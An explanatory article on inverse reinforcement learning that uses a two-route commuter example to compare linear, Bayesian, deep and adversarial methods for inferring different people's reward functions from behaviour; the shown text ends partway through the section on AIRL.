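# Learning different people's reward functions from their behaviour with linear, nonlinear and sequence models

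## The problem of reading different people's goals from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers what people want from what they do. It takes a record of behaviour, such as a driver's trips or a pilot's manoeuvres, and produces a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it. Engineers have used it to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres from an expert's flights, and Google has used it to recommend routes based on its users' journeys. Economists do much the same under another name when they infer consumers' tastes from purchases.

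A demonstrator is the person, or the vehicle operated by people, such as a ship, whose recorded behaviour is used to learn a reward function. One reward function is enough for one demonstrator, but with thousands, researchers must decide whether to fit a single function to all of them (a shared reward) or let it vary. This decision is hard because different goals are only one of several reasons people behave differently.

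### States, actions and rewards

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which models someone making a sequence of choices. A state s describes the situation at one moment, such as a traveller's location and the time. An action a is one of the choices available in that state. The transition dynamics T(s′ | s, a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy π(a | s) describes how someone behaves by giving the probability of each action in each state. The reward function r(s, a) explains why they behave that way, and a discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks later rewards.

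Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function r and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines IRL as the reverse problem, in which the researcher has a Markov decision process without its reward function, plus a set of recorded sequences of states and actions, and looks for the reward function that best explains those sequences. A common simple form is linear, r(s, a) = w_1 φ_1(s, a) + … + w_k φ_k(s, a), where each φ is a feature the designer chose and each w is a weight the method learns.

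### A traveller with two routes

A traveller can take one of two routes to work. Route A takes 20 minutes and has a $4 toll, while Route B takes 35 minutes and has no toll. The reward of a route is −w_t × minutes − w_c × dollars.

Hurried travellers have the weights (w_t, w_c) = (0.2, 0.25), so route A is worth −5 to them and route B −7. Thrifty travellers have the weights (0.1, 0.875), so A is worth −5.5 to them and B −3.5. The ratio w_t/w_c determines how much a traveller will pay to save time, which is up to $48 an hour for a hurried traveller and about $7 for a thrifty one. The toll on route A is $4 to save 15 minutes, or $16 an hour, so hurried travellers prefer A and thrifty travellers prefer B.

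If people always took the better option, hurried travellers would be on route A every single day. Real people are less regular than that, and most modern IRL therefore assumes a soft-optimal policy, under which better actions are more frequent but worse ones still occur. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value. With two routes this comes to

P(A) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = sigmoid(15 w_t − 4 w_c),

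where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). For hurried travellers the gap is 3 − 1 = 2, and they take route A 88% of the time. For thrifty travellers it is 1.5 − 3.5 = −2, and they take it 12% of the time.

A longer journey contains many choices, and an action then counts for what it leads to as well as for what it brings at once. Three equations define the soft-optimal policy in general:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

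V(s) = log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the long-run value of an action and V is the value of a state. On a trip with a fixed destination, soft value iteration sets V to zero at the destination and works backwards. V behaves like a softened maximum of Q. At the fork between the two routes, a hurried traveller has V = log(e^−5 + e^−7) = −4.87, slightly more than the value of route A alone. If a station just before the fork offers a free train that takes 25 minutes, the train is worth −5, the same as route A. With no discounting, the hurried traveller still drives on 53% of the time, because driving on leaves two routes to choose from.

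### Where the problem came from

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) traces the problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it in 1964 under the name inverse optimal control. His version starts with a rule that steers a machine and seeks the cost that the rule minimises.

Economists came to this problem through structural estimation, which fits a model of people's preferences to their choices. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* describe the best-known case. Harold Zurcher managed a bus fleet in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. The economist John Rust estimated the payoffs that Zurcher was most likely maximising. Such estimates are useful because they allow predictions about conditions with no precedent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,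 give the example of Denmark, where a very high tax on new cars had varied so little that past data could not directly show the effect of a cut. Economists instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed how the market would change under other taxes.

In machine learning, the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour dates from Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell was thinking of models of human and animal behaviour, where rewards are difficult to specify by hand. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) derived three algorithms. Two need the demonstrator's whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, find that Russell's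 abstract had already raised a difficulty, which is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. To choose among them, Ng and Russell added a rule of thumb that favours the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

Economists and machine learning researchers derived the same formula from different assumptions. In the economists' model, the traveller always takes the best route, but each route's value changes daily by a random shock that the traveller sees and the observer doesn't. In the machine learning model, there are no shocks, and the traveller gets a bonus for entropy, that is, for keeping choices spread out. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution, both models give the same Q, the same policy and the same distribution of recorded behaviour,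 so no amount of such data could show which model is right.

### Why demonstrators differ

Heterogeneity means differences in behaviour between demonstrators, whatever their cause. Suppose one commuter takes route A 88% of the time and another takes it 12% of the time. The obvious explanation is that they have different goals, with one wanting to save time and the other wanting to save money.

But the second commuter could have the same weights as the first and face different circumstances. If roadworks stretch route A to 40 minutes on her side of town, a hurried traveller's gap becomes 0.2 × (35 − 40) − 1 = −2, and she takes route A 12% of the time, just as a thrifty traveller would. A model can get this right only if someone recorded the roadworks. The same problem arises with ships. *Does Latent Context Help* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo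 ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic, where crews cross a corridor quickly in open water and slowly under heavy ice. If the data included their speeds but not the ice, some captains would look cautious and others bold.

Skill, broadly defined to include knowledge, is another possible cause. A hurried commuter who wrongly believes that route A takes 40 minutes behaves like one for whom it does. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) criticise most methods for treating demonstrators as ideal or nearly so, and propose estimating biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge along with what people want.

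Travellers' choices also vary by chance. A hurried traveller takes route B on about one day in eight, so anyone who sorts travellers by a single recorded trip will classify about one in eight hurried travellers as thrifty.

Rawat and Rust point out that an optimal decision-maker would generally take one definite action in each state, and that the choices look random only because the observer sees less than the decision-maker does. On that reading, what looks like chance is the effect of circumstances that the observer didn't record. But the soft-optimal formula can account for such circumstances only if they are independent from one decision to the next. Roadworks that last a month affect the same commuters in the same way every day, so a model without a variable for roadworks will probably fit the pattern as a difference in goals.

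### Five approaches, and two ways in which they differ

Researchers have tried five broad ways of dealing with all this.

- Linear rewards put one weight on each of a few chosen features, as in the traveller example.
- Shared nonlinear rewards replace the weighted sum with one neural network that serves everyone.
- Reward types sort demonstrators, or single moments of their behaviour, into a few groups with a reward function each.
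- Individual rewards give every demonstrator a reward function of their own, usually made of a shared part and a personal part, which may depend on a latent context (a hidden variable that the model infers from the person's past behaviour).
- Sequence models, which are recurrent networks or transformers, predict the next action from the history of states and actions and use no reward at all.

Sequence models have a simpler relative in behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of a policy from pairs of states and actions.

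The approaches differ in capacity, the range of functions a model can represent. Suppose that all commuters are hurried before nine o'clock and thrifty afterwards. A neural network with the hour among its inputs can represent this with one shared reward, but a linear reward in minutes, dollars and the hour cannot. The hour is the same on both routes, so it adds the same amount to both rewards and doesn't affect the difference between them. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues prove the general result that, in their linear model, a feature that stays constant throughout a voyage has no effect on the policy. An analyst with only the linear model might wrongly conclude that early and late commuters are different kinds of people, because the model lacks the capacity to represent their shared reward.

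They also differ in inductive bias, the assumptions that make a model settle on one explanation when others fit the data equally well. Even with plenty of data on hurried travellers, if all of it comes from today's times and tolls, the figure of 88% requires only that 15 w_t − 4 w_c = 2. The true weights satisfy this, and so do (0.133, 0), which describe someone who does not care about money. A method that favours small weights would choose (0.124, −0.033), which describe someone who likes paying tolls. If the designer adds the assumption that nobody likes to pay, the method would choose (0.133, 0) instead. All three pairs of weights fit today's behaviour perfectly, but if the toll rises to $8, the true weights give 73% for route A, while (0.133, 0) still gives 88%.

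### What counts as a new case

Researchers need to test such a model on data it wasn't trained on, and they hold data back in different ways. The easiest test uses new decisions by people who are already in the training data. For example, a model trained on forty of a commuter's trips must predict the next ten. A table of everyone's habits would do well on this test without representing anyone's goals.

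New people are harder to model because they have no entry in the table. For a commuter it has never seen, the model must rely on the features of the trip and perhaps a few of the commuter's earlier choices. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues trained on 134 ships and tested on 41 others, reserving three voyages from each test ship for the models that infer a latent context. A separate test used later months and mostly ships from the training set, so it mainly covered familiar demonstrators under somewhat different conditions.

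A new environment is a setting whose layout, dynamics or available choices differ from those in the training data, such as one with a higher toll, a new bridge or a closed strait. Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the preferences behind it stay the same. With the toll at $8, the hurried travellers' true weights give the correct 73%, while a memorised habit still gives 88%. But the argument assumes that the method found the right reward function. The money-blind weights also give 88%, so at the new toll this wrong reward does no better than the habit.

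### How to keep score

The most common measure is held-out log-likelihood. For each decision outside the training data, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the demonstrator's actual action, then average over decisions. The result is in nats per decision, and higher values (closer to zero) are better.

With equal numbers of hurried and thrifty travellers, a model that cannot tell them apart does best by giving each route 50%, for a score of log 0.5 = −0.69. A model with the right weights for each traveller scores 0.88 × log 0.88 + 0.12 × log 0.12 = −0.37. The difference of 0.33 nats means that the better model gives the true action 39% more probability on a geometric average, since exp(0.33) − 1 = 0.39. No model can beat −0.37 in the long run because the remaining uncertainty is due to chance, so a score well below zero does not by itself mean the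 model has failed.

The measured gain also depends on how results are averaged. When Vaidheeswaran and colleagues replaced a linear shared reward with a neural network, the gain was 30% averaged over decisions and 51% averaged over ships. The second figure is larger because the linear model did very badly on a few ships.

A model that predicts single steps well can still produce poor routes. If it is right 99% of the time at each step, it has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps without an error, and one wrong turn can lead to places its training data didn't cover. Researchers therefore also have the model produce whole routes and compare them with the real ones. Barnes and colleagues count exact matches and also measure overlap, the road segments common to both routes as a share of all the segments in either. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance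 from any point on one route to the nearest point on the other.

Reward transfer tests the reward function itself. The researcher fixes the learned reward, trains a new policy on it from scratch, and measures how well that policy performs. In the Arctic study, the measure is the share of voyages that reach their destination within 512 steps, and an agent that moves at random scores 9%. The new policy is tested on the same map the reward was learned on. The score counts only arrivals, so an agent that reaches its destination through ice that every real captain avoided counts as a full success.

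These measures can lead to very different conclusions. Barnes and colleagues compared a sparse linear reward with a version that added a neural network, using car journeys in a group of metropolitan areas. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) fell from 26.7 to 2.9, but the overlap with real routes barely changed, from 0.710 to 0.709. Part of the reason may be that log-likelihood has no lower bound, while overlap cannot fall below zero. A single trip can therefore worsen the log-likelihood by an arbitrarily large amount if the model gave almost no probability to the route taken.

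## Linear rewards with a few weights on chosen features

Linear rewards, such as the commuter's weighted sum of minutes and dollars, need little data because the method learns only a few weights, and a planner then works out the behaviour that follows from them. A linear reward is usually written as r = θ·φ, where θ is the list of weights and φ is the list of features.

The best early demonstration, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), fitted one shared reward to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, but the reward had only 22 features, which counted a route's miles on each class of road and its turns of each kind. The researchers trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, about 1,850, and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations. On average, the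 predicted route matched the driver's real route for 78.8% of the distance.

A planner that took the fastest route, with no learned preferences, scored 72.4%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the map and the planner, and the weights added about six points. The planner also makes it possible to use the same few weights for many destinations. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers' preferences don't depend on their destination, so weights learned on trips to the airport also apply to trips to the stadium, whereas a table of memorised turns would need data on every destination.

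### Matching feature totals

The taxi model builds on an idea from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Summing each feature along a journey, with later steps discounted, and averaging over journeys gives a list of feature totals, μ. Because the reward is linear, a policy's average reward is θ·μ, so two policies with the same totals earn the same average reward whatever the weights are.

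A hurried traveller who takes route A 88% of the time averages 21.8 minutes and $3.52 a trip, for a reward of −0.2 × 21.8 − 0.25 × 3.52 = −5.24. Any other way of travelling that averages 21.8 minutes and $3.52 is worth −5.24 to that traveller too. A machine can therefore do as well as the demonstrator without knowing what the demonstrator wants. Abbeel and Ng's simpler algorithm finds such a policy as follows:

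1. Average the demonstrator's feature totals over the recorded journeys.
2. Pick any starting policy and compute its totals.
3. Set the weights to the demonstrator's totals minus the model's, which gives a reward that favours the demonstrator.
4. Plan the best policy for that reward and compute its totals.
5. Mix the new policy with the previous mixture so that the totals come as close as possible to the demonstrator's, then return to step 3 until the gap is small.

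Suppose the starting policy always takes route B. The features are minus minutes and minus dollars, since the traveller's reward subtracts both, so step 3 gives the weights (35 − 21.8, 0 − 3.52) = (13.2, −3.52). The best policy for these weights always takes route A. Mixing the two policies, with A 88% of the time and B 12% of the time, matches the totals exactly, so the algorithm stops. The mixture reproduces the behaviour, but the negative weight on minus dollars implies that the traveller likes paying tolls. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that they guarantee only a policy that performs about as well as the demonstrator, and not the correct weights.

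The weights can still be informative, and an engineer can check them quickly. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned each style separately from 15 features for lanes and distances to other cars. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first; +0.234 for the "nasty" style, which aimed to hit as many cars as possible; and 0.009 for a style that stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars.

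In a grid of 128 × 128 cells, the method also approached the demonstrator's performance with far fewer journeys than methods that copied actions directly. But the test strongly favoured the method, because the true reward was linear in the features it used. When the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, Abbeel and Ng show that the loss in performance grows only in proportion to the largest error in the approximation. They add that a linear reward with a separate feature for every state and action can represent any reward function. The capacity of a linear reward therefore depends on its features, and a designer can always increase it by adding more.

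### Choosing among the policies that match

Many policies can have the same feature totals. If the travellers also had a third route, C, which took 27.5 minutes and had a $2 toll, they could average 21.8 minutes and $3.52 by taking A 88% of the time and B 12%, or by taking A 76% of the time and C 24%. Feature matching gives no basis for choosing between these two policies.

Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the totals allow. For the three routes, it is about 80% for A, 17% for C and a little under 4% for B. The general solution has a simple form:

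P(route) = exp(θ·f) / Z

Here f is the route's feature totals and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With two routes, this is the traveller's sigmoid formula. The θ that matches the totals is also the θ that gives the recorded routes the highest likelihood.

A city has far too many routes to list, so the algorithm works with states:

1. Run soft value iteration back from the destination under the current weights to get the soft-optimal policy.
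2. Start at the origin and work forwards, using the policy to compute how often the model expects to visit each state. Multiply by the features to get the model's totals.
3. Subtract the model's totals from the demonstrators' totals. The result is the gradient of the log-likelihood, so move the weights a small distance in that direction and start again.

With both weights at zero, the model gives each of the two original routes a probability of 50%, so its expected trip takes 27.5 minutes and costs $2.00. The demonstrators average 21.8 minutes and $3.52. The gradient is 27.5 − 21.8 = 5.7 for the weight on minutes and 2.00 − 3.52 = −1.52 for the weight on dollars. A step of size 0.01 changes the weights to (0.057, −0.015) and raises the probability of route A from 50% to 71%.

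The log-likelihood has no false peaks, so small enough steps lead to a best fit from any starting point. This is an advantage over neural networks, whose fits can depend on where training starts. But here every pair of weights along a line fits equally well. Each step moves the weights in the direction (15, −4), because the routes differ by 15 minutes and $4. Starting from zero, the weights end at (0.124, −0.033), which again describes someone who likes tolls. More trips at the same toll wouldn't narrow the choice. If the toll is $8 on some days and hurried travellers take route A on 73% of them, the data add a second equation, 15 w_t − 8 w_c = 1, and the only solution is the true pair (0.2, 0.25).

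### When the outcome of an action is uncertain

The taxi model treats the road network as predictable. For environments with chance in them, the 2008 method uses an approximation that overvalues risky choices. For example, a bridge might be open half the time, with the rest of the trip worth −2 if it is open and −10 if it is shut, while a safe road is worth −5. The bridge is worth −6 on average, so the safe road is better. But the method averages the exponentials of the two values, which gives the bridge a value of log(0.5 e^−2 + 0.5 e^−10) = −2.69, and the model predicts that 91% of travellers will take it. In effect, the model treats travellers as if they could partly control whether the bridge is open.

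*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) fixed this by letting each action depend only on what the traveller has already seen. The model then averages the values themselves, so Q contains the average of V over possible next states. The bridge is now worth −6, and 27% of travellers take it. The gradient is still the demonstrators' feature totals minus the model's, and the problem is still convex. The paper also proves that, among all predictors given only the feature totals and the dynamics, this one has the smallest worst-case log-loss.

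They tested it on five deliberately noisy hovering flights in a helicopter simulator. The best controller for the learned cost did at least as well as the demonstrations, and often better, when measured by the cost function that had produced them. A rival method that looked for a cost under which the flights were optimal did poorly, because no optimal flight had the same feature totals as the noisy ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle to models of very large populations of interacting agents.

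### Keeping the uncertainty about the weights

A single fitted θ hides how many other weights would have fitted as well. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead gives every candidate θ a probability. It starts with a prior, P(θ), and multiplies it by the probability of each recorded action under that candidate. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the likelihood of one action is

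P(a | s, θ) = exp(c Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q*(s, b)),

where Q* is the value of an action if the person behaves perfectly afterwards, and c expresses how reliably the person picks the best action.

A researcher might consider two candidates for the hurried travellers' weights, the true weights (0.2, 0.25) and weights that ignore money (0.133, 0), each with a prior probability of one half and with c = 1. Both make the same prediction at today's toll, so the odds stay even however many trips the researcher records at that toll, and the Bayesian method keeps both candidates instead of settling on one that could be wrong. At an $8 toll, they predict that 73% and 88% of trips will take route A, and the Bayesian forecast is the average, 81%. One trip on route B at the new toll then raises the probability of the true weights to 69%.

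Researchers can compute the full posterior distribution over rewards exactly only in toy problems, so they sample from it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes Ramachandran and Amir's procedure. It starts at a random reward, proposes a neighbouring one, and moves there with probability min(1, p′/p), where p and p′ are the posterior probabilities of the current and proposed rewards. Over time, it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Every proposal requires a new plan, which takes a lot of computation, although *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the previous plan is usually a good starting point. According to the same paper, a practical advantage is that the data can consist of partial journeys or even isolated state-action pairs.

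Users who need a single reward often take the average of the samples. This makes sense for linear rewards because a policy's value is linear in θ. Its average value over the samples therefore equals its value under the average weights, so the best policy for the average weights also has the highest average value. According to *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Choi and Kim objected in 2011 that the average includes many rewards that fit the demonstrations badly and can lead to a policy that contradicts what the person did. They preferred the most probable reward. Both claims can be true, since the policy with the highest average value need not reproduce the recorded behaviour. Choi and Kim's objection matters more for predicting a commuter's route than for planning one for her.

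Bayesian IRL's use of Q* is also disputed. Suppose three equally good routes lead to work, and two of them share their first road. At the first junction, Q* gives both directions the same value, so the lone route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues compared the two formulas without the rest of the Bayesian method, and the version with Q* matched 77.3% of the distance against 78.8% for maximum entropy. The gap is small, and the maximum-entropy formula also behaves oddly when a mapmaker draws one road as two parallel ones, because it then predicts that more drivers will go that way. Bayesian IRL doesn't depend on Q*, since a researcher can put a prior on θ and use the soft-optimal likelihood instead. With a flat prior, the most probable θ is then the maximum-entropy fit.

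### Attributes that stay the same all journey

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues prove that a demonstrator's fixed attributes cannot affect the policy of a model with a linear reward. Of the 20 features they used for Arctic ships, nine describe the ship and do not change during a voyage.

Let c now be the weighted sum of the constant attributes. These attributes add c to the reward at every step. With a fixed horizon of H steps, a ship at time t has H − t steps left, so they add c(H − t) to V and to the Q of every action. The policy depends only on Q − V, so c cancels. The model therefore steers large and small ships the same way, however large the weight on size.

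The proof requires that the attributes enter the reward only through their own weights, and that every available course of action leads to the same number of further rewarded steps. The second condition holds if the voyage always lasts H steps. It also holds for the two-route commuter, who makes a single choice, which is why the hour of the day cancelled there. But ships in the Arctic model stop collecting reward when they reach their goal, where V is zero. A route that reaches the goal in n steps collects nc, so the attributes cancel only if all routes have the same number of steps. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues write that the same argument applies with this boundary, but that isn't true in general.

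Suppose two otherwise equal routes to a port take 10 and 12 steps, and c is −0.5. The attributes subtract 5 from the first route's reward and 6 from the second's, so the ship takes the shorter route 73% of the time, instead of 50% without them. The gradient also shows this dependence on length. For a constant attribute, it equals the attribute's value times the difference between the average length of the real voyages and that of the model's, so it is zero only if the two averages agree. The taxi model had a constant feature like this, a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds on every road segment, which penalised routes made up of many short roads.

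The Arctic results also fit this reading. Without the nine attributes, the linear model's held-out log-likelihood fell from −1.76 to −1.90, the same as guessing at random among the available moves. If the attributes had cancelled, removing them should have made almost no difference. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues use their proof to argue that the drop isn't evidence that the attributes affect route choice. But the proof doesn't cover voyages that end at a goal, so a penalty per step that varies from ship to ship could plausibly explain the drop, though no experiment in the study isolates this effect.

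The limit is therefore narrower than the one claimed in the proof, but still severe. A ship's size can change how strongly the model favours routes with fewer steps, but it cannot make large ships avoid ice more than small ones do, because every ship has the same weight on ice.

### Adding the differences by hand

A designer can avoid this problem with interaction features, which multiply a constant attribute by something that varies between routes. Let z be 1 for thrifty travellers and 0 for hurried ones, and add z × minutes and z × dollars to the reward. With extra weights of −0.1 and 0.625, a traveller with z = 1 has the thrifty weights (0.1, 0.875), and everyone else keeps (0.2, 0.25). The fitting problem is still convex, and the weights are still readable. If z is instead 1 for trips after nine o'clock, the same two features describe commuters who are hurried before nine and thrifty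 afterwards.

But someone has to record z and choose the right features to multiply it by. The Arctic data have nine constant attributes and 11 features that vary, which makes 99 possible products, not counting thresholds or combinations of three. A designer who knows shipping would pick a few, since adding all of them gives up much of the simplicity that made linear rewards attractive.

When nobody knows which attribute matters, the designer can multiply every feature by a marker for each person. This fits a separate θ to each person, so the number of weights is the number of features times the number of people. The 25 taxi drivers would need 550 weights instead of 22. Ziebart and colleagues thought it would be easy to personalise route recommendations by observing a single driver, but their tests pooled all 25.

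Estimating even two weights can take a lot of data. Suppose a hurried commuter makes 20 trips at a $4 toll and 20 at an $8 toll. Her true weight on dollars is 0.25, but the standard error of its estimate is about 0.21, so it is hard to tell her from someone who doesn't care about money. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 730 trips, or roughly a year of commuting both ways. If 25 such commuters share the same weights, pooling their 1,000 trips reduces it to 0.04.

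Abbeel and Ng give a general bound. To come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where k is the number of features and each feature lies between 0 and 1. With 22 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible total reward and 95% confidence, that is about 30,000 journeys, and separate fits need that many for each person. The bound covers the worst case, and two minutes of driving per style were enough in the simulator. The taxi drivers, with an average of about 370 usable trips each, might have supplied enough data for individual weights. Most people leave a much thinner record, and a driver who is new to the system leaves none.

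## Nonlinear rewards with one neural network for everyone

A neural network can learn the products of features that the designer of a linear reward has to write by hand. The linear reward for commuters who are hurried before nine o'clock and thrifty afterwards needed two extra features, z × minutes and z × dollars, where z is 1 after nine and 0 before. If no trip takes more than an hour, one hidden unit that computes max(0, minutes − 60(1 − z)) can replace z × minutes, because it equals minutes when z is 1 and zero when z is 0. A second unit does the same for dollars. Adding 0.1 times the first unit to the reward and subtracting 0.625 times the second changes the hurried weights to the thrifty ones after nine. Training can find such units from the raw inputs, even if nobody suspected that the hour mattered.

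The main argument for fitting one flexible reward to everybody is that much of what looks like personal taste could be one set of preferences applied to different circumstances. If a ship's size and the ice thickness are both inputs, a single function can favour routes around thick ice for large ships and through it for small ones, even if the captains all want the same things. Pooling also reduces the data needed, as it did with linear rewards, and a shared reward can be used to predict the behaviour of someone with no history.

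Vaidheeswaran and colleagues' results on Arctic ships support the argument. Their nonlinear shared reward predicted better than the linear one for 36 of 41 ships left out of training. For the ship the linear model predicted worst, the score rose from −5.04 to −1.51 nats per decision. Adding a latent context for each ship made the predictions worse. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) applies the same idea to car drivers, with a reward and a policy that both depend on the context of the trip.

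But the data have to include the relevant circumstances. If a hurried traveller and a thrifty one leave for the same office at the same hour, and no recorded feature distinguishes them, any shared reward gives both the same forecast, however large the network.

### The same gradient, passed back through a network

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the maximum-entropy method works with neural networks almost unchanged. The network computes each state's reward from its features, and the planning and the counting of expected visits work as before. The algorithm then compares the demonstrators' visits to each state with the model's expected visits, and uses the chain rule to pass the differences back through the network and adjust its weights (backpropagation).

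The gradient of the log-likelihood is

∂L/∂θ = Σ_s (μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s)) ∂r(s)/∂θ,

where μ_D(s) is the demonstrators' number of visits to a state and μ_θ(s) is the model's. In the two-route example, the untrained model takes each route half the time and hurried travellers take route A 88% of the time, so the differences are +0.38 for A and −0.38 for B. In a linear reward, raising the weight on minutes by one lowers the reward of A by 20 and of B by 35. The gradient is therefore 0.38 × (−20) − 0.38 × (−35) = 5.7, the same figure that feature matching gave. A network receives the same +0.38 and −0.38, and only the last factor in the formula changes. The linear method is the special case of a network with no hidden layer. With hidden layers, the fitting problem is no longer convex.

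To test whether the network could learn interactions, Wulfmeier and colleagues built a map of randomly coloured blue and red cells. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A linear reward can't represent this rule, because turning a given cell blue would always change the reward by the same amount, whatever colour the other cells were. The network reconstructed the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations.

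A rival method used Gaussian processes, which assume that states with similar features have similar rewards. This assumption was wrong for this map, because patterns with four and five blue cells can differ in a single cell and still have opposite rewards. The method gave wrong rewards for colour patterns missing from its training data. On a different map, where the reward depended on distances to coloured objects, the Gaussian process learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. The network also overfitted slightly more when the researchers added irrelevant colours.

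A program generated all of these demonstrations from one known reward and made 30% of the actions random. They show that a network can learn complicated interactions from behaviour, but not that people's preferences contain such interactions.

The network is also harder to interpret than a linear reward, where an engineer can look up the value of a minute. In the commuter network, a minute has one value before nine and another afterwards, and in a network with 20 inputs its value may change with any of them. An engineer can still add ten minutes to a particular trip and see how the reward changes, but the result may not hold for another trip.

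### Sampling when planning is too hard

Deep maximum-entropy IRL solves a planning problem at every training step, which requires known dynamics and a manageable number of states. A robot arm driven by motor torques offers neither. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, therefore estimated the difficult part from samples. The difficult part is Z, the sum of exp(reward) over every possible trajectory τ. If M sampled trajectories come from a known distribution q, then

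Z ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(r(τ_j)) / q(τ_j).

Dividing by q corrects for the fact that q produces some trajectories more often than others, but the estimate is still poor if q rarely produces the good ones. For a hurried traveller, Z is e^−5 + e^−7 = 0.0076. If q produces route A only 1% of the time, a set of 20 samples has an 82% chance of not including it. Without route A, the estimate is 0.0009, about eight times too small.

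Finn and colleagues solved this by sampling from the policy they were training. In each round, the robot runs its current policy, and the algorithm refits the reward to all the samples collected so far, then improves the policy for the new reward. The samples move towards high-reward trajectories, which contribute most to Z.

With a flexible reward, training can also raise the demonstrations' reward without limit if a small batch of samples contains nothing like them, because the estimate of Z stays the same. Finn and colleagues report that this often happened until they added the demonstrations to the samples. They also penalised rewards that changed abruptly during a trajectory and, for tasks with a clear endpoint, pushed the reward to rise steadily over each demonstration. The method thus replaces hand-chosen features with assumptions about how the reward changes over a trajectory.

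A PR2 robot learned to pour almonds from one cup into another. A person guided its arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations, and a camera supplied the position of the target cup. The robot succeeded 84.7% of the time with a neural network reward, but never with a simpler reward built from weighted squares and products of the inputs. This is good evidence that some real tasks need more than a simple formula on raw inputs, although the simple formula might have worked with well-chosen features.

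However, the robot achieved the 84.7% with the controller it learned together with the reward. When Finn and colleagues trained a new controller on the same reward, success fell to 34%. They explain that, for complex movements, the learned rewards tend to account for the demonstrations only locally. On an easier task, placing a plate in a dish rack, both controllers succeeded every time.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

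Guided cost learning is closely related to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, produces examples and another, the discriminator, estimates whether an example is real or generated. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) proves that a sampling method for maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to a GAN if the discriminator also receives the generator's probability of producing each example.

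Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a practical method, AIRL, by applying it to single decisions. Applying it to whole trajectories made the estimates too noisy. On a simulated running robot, the whole-trajectory version scored −671, compared with 1,840 for AIRL and 1,811 for the demonstrator.

AIRL's discriminator gives the probability that a decision came from a demonstrator and not from the policy π:

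D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here f is a neural network. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the policy and record its decisions.
2. Adjust f so that D separates the demonstrators' decisions from the policy's as well as possible.
3. Improve the policy, using log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

Substituting the formula for D shows that the reward in step 3 equals f − log π. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so step 3 trains a soft-optimal policy for the reward f.

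Suppose that the demonstrators and the policy reach state s equally often, and that the demonstrators choose action a there with probability π_E(a | s). The most accurate discriminator then outputs π_E / (π_E + π). AIRL's formula has the same form, with exp(f) in place of π_E, so f = log π_E. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, log π_E equals the advantage, Q − V.

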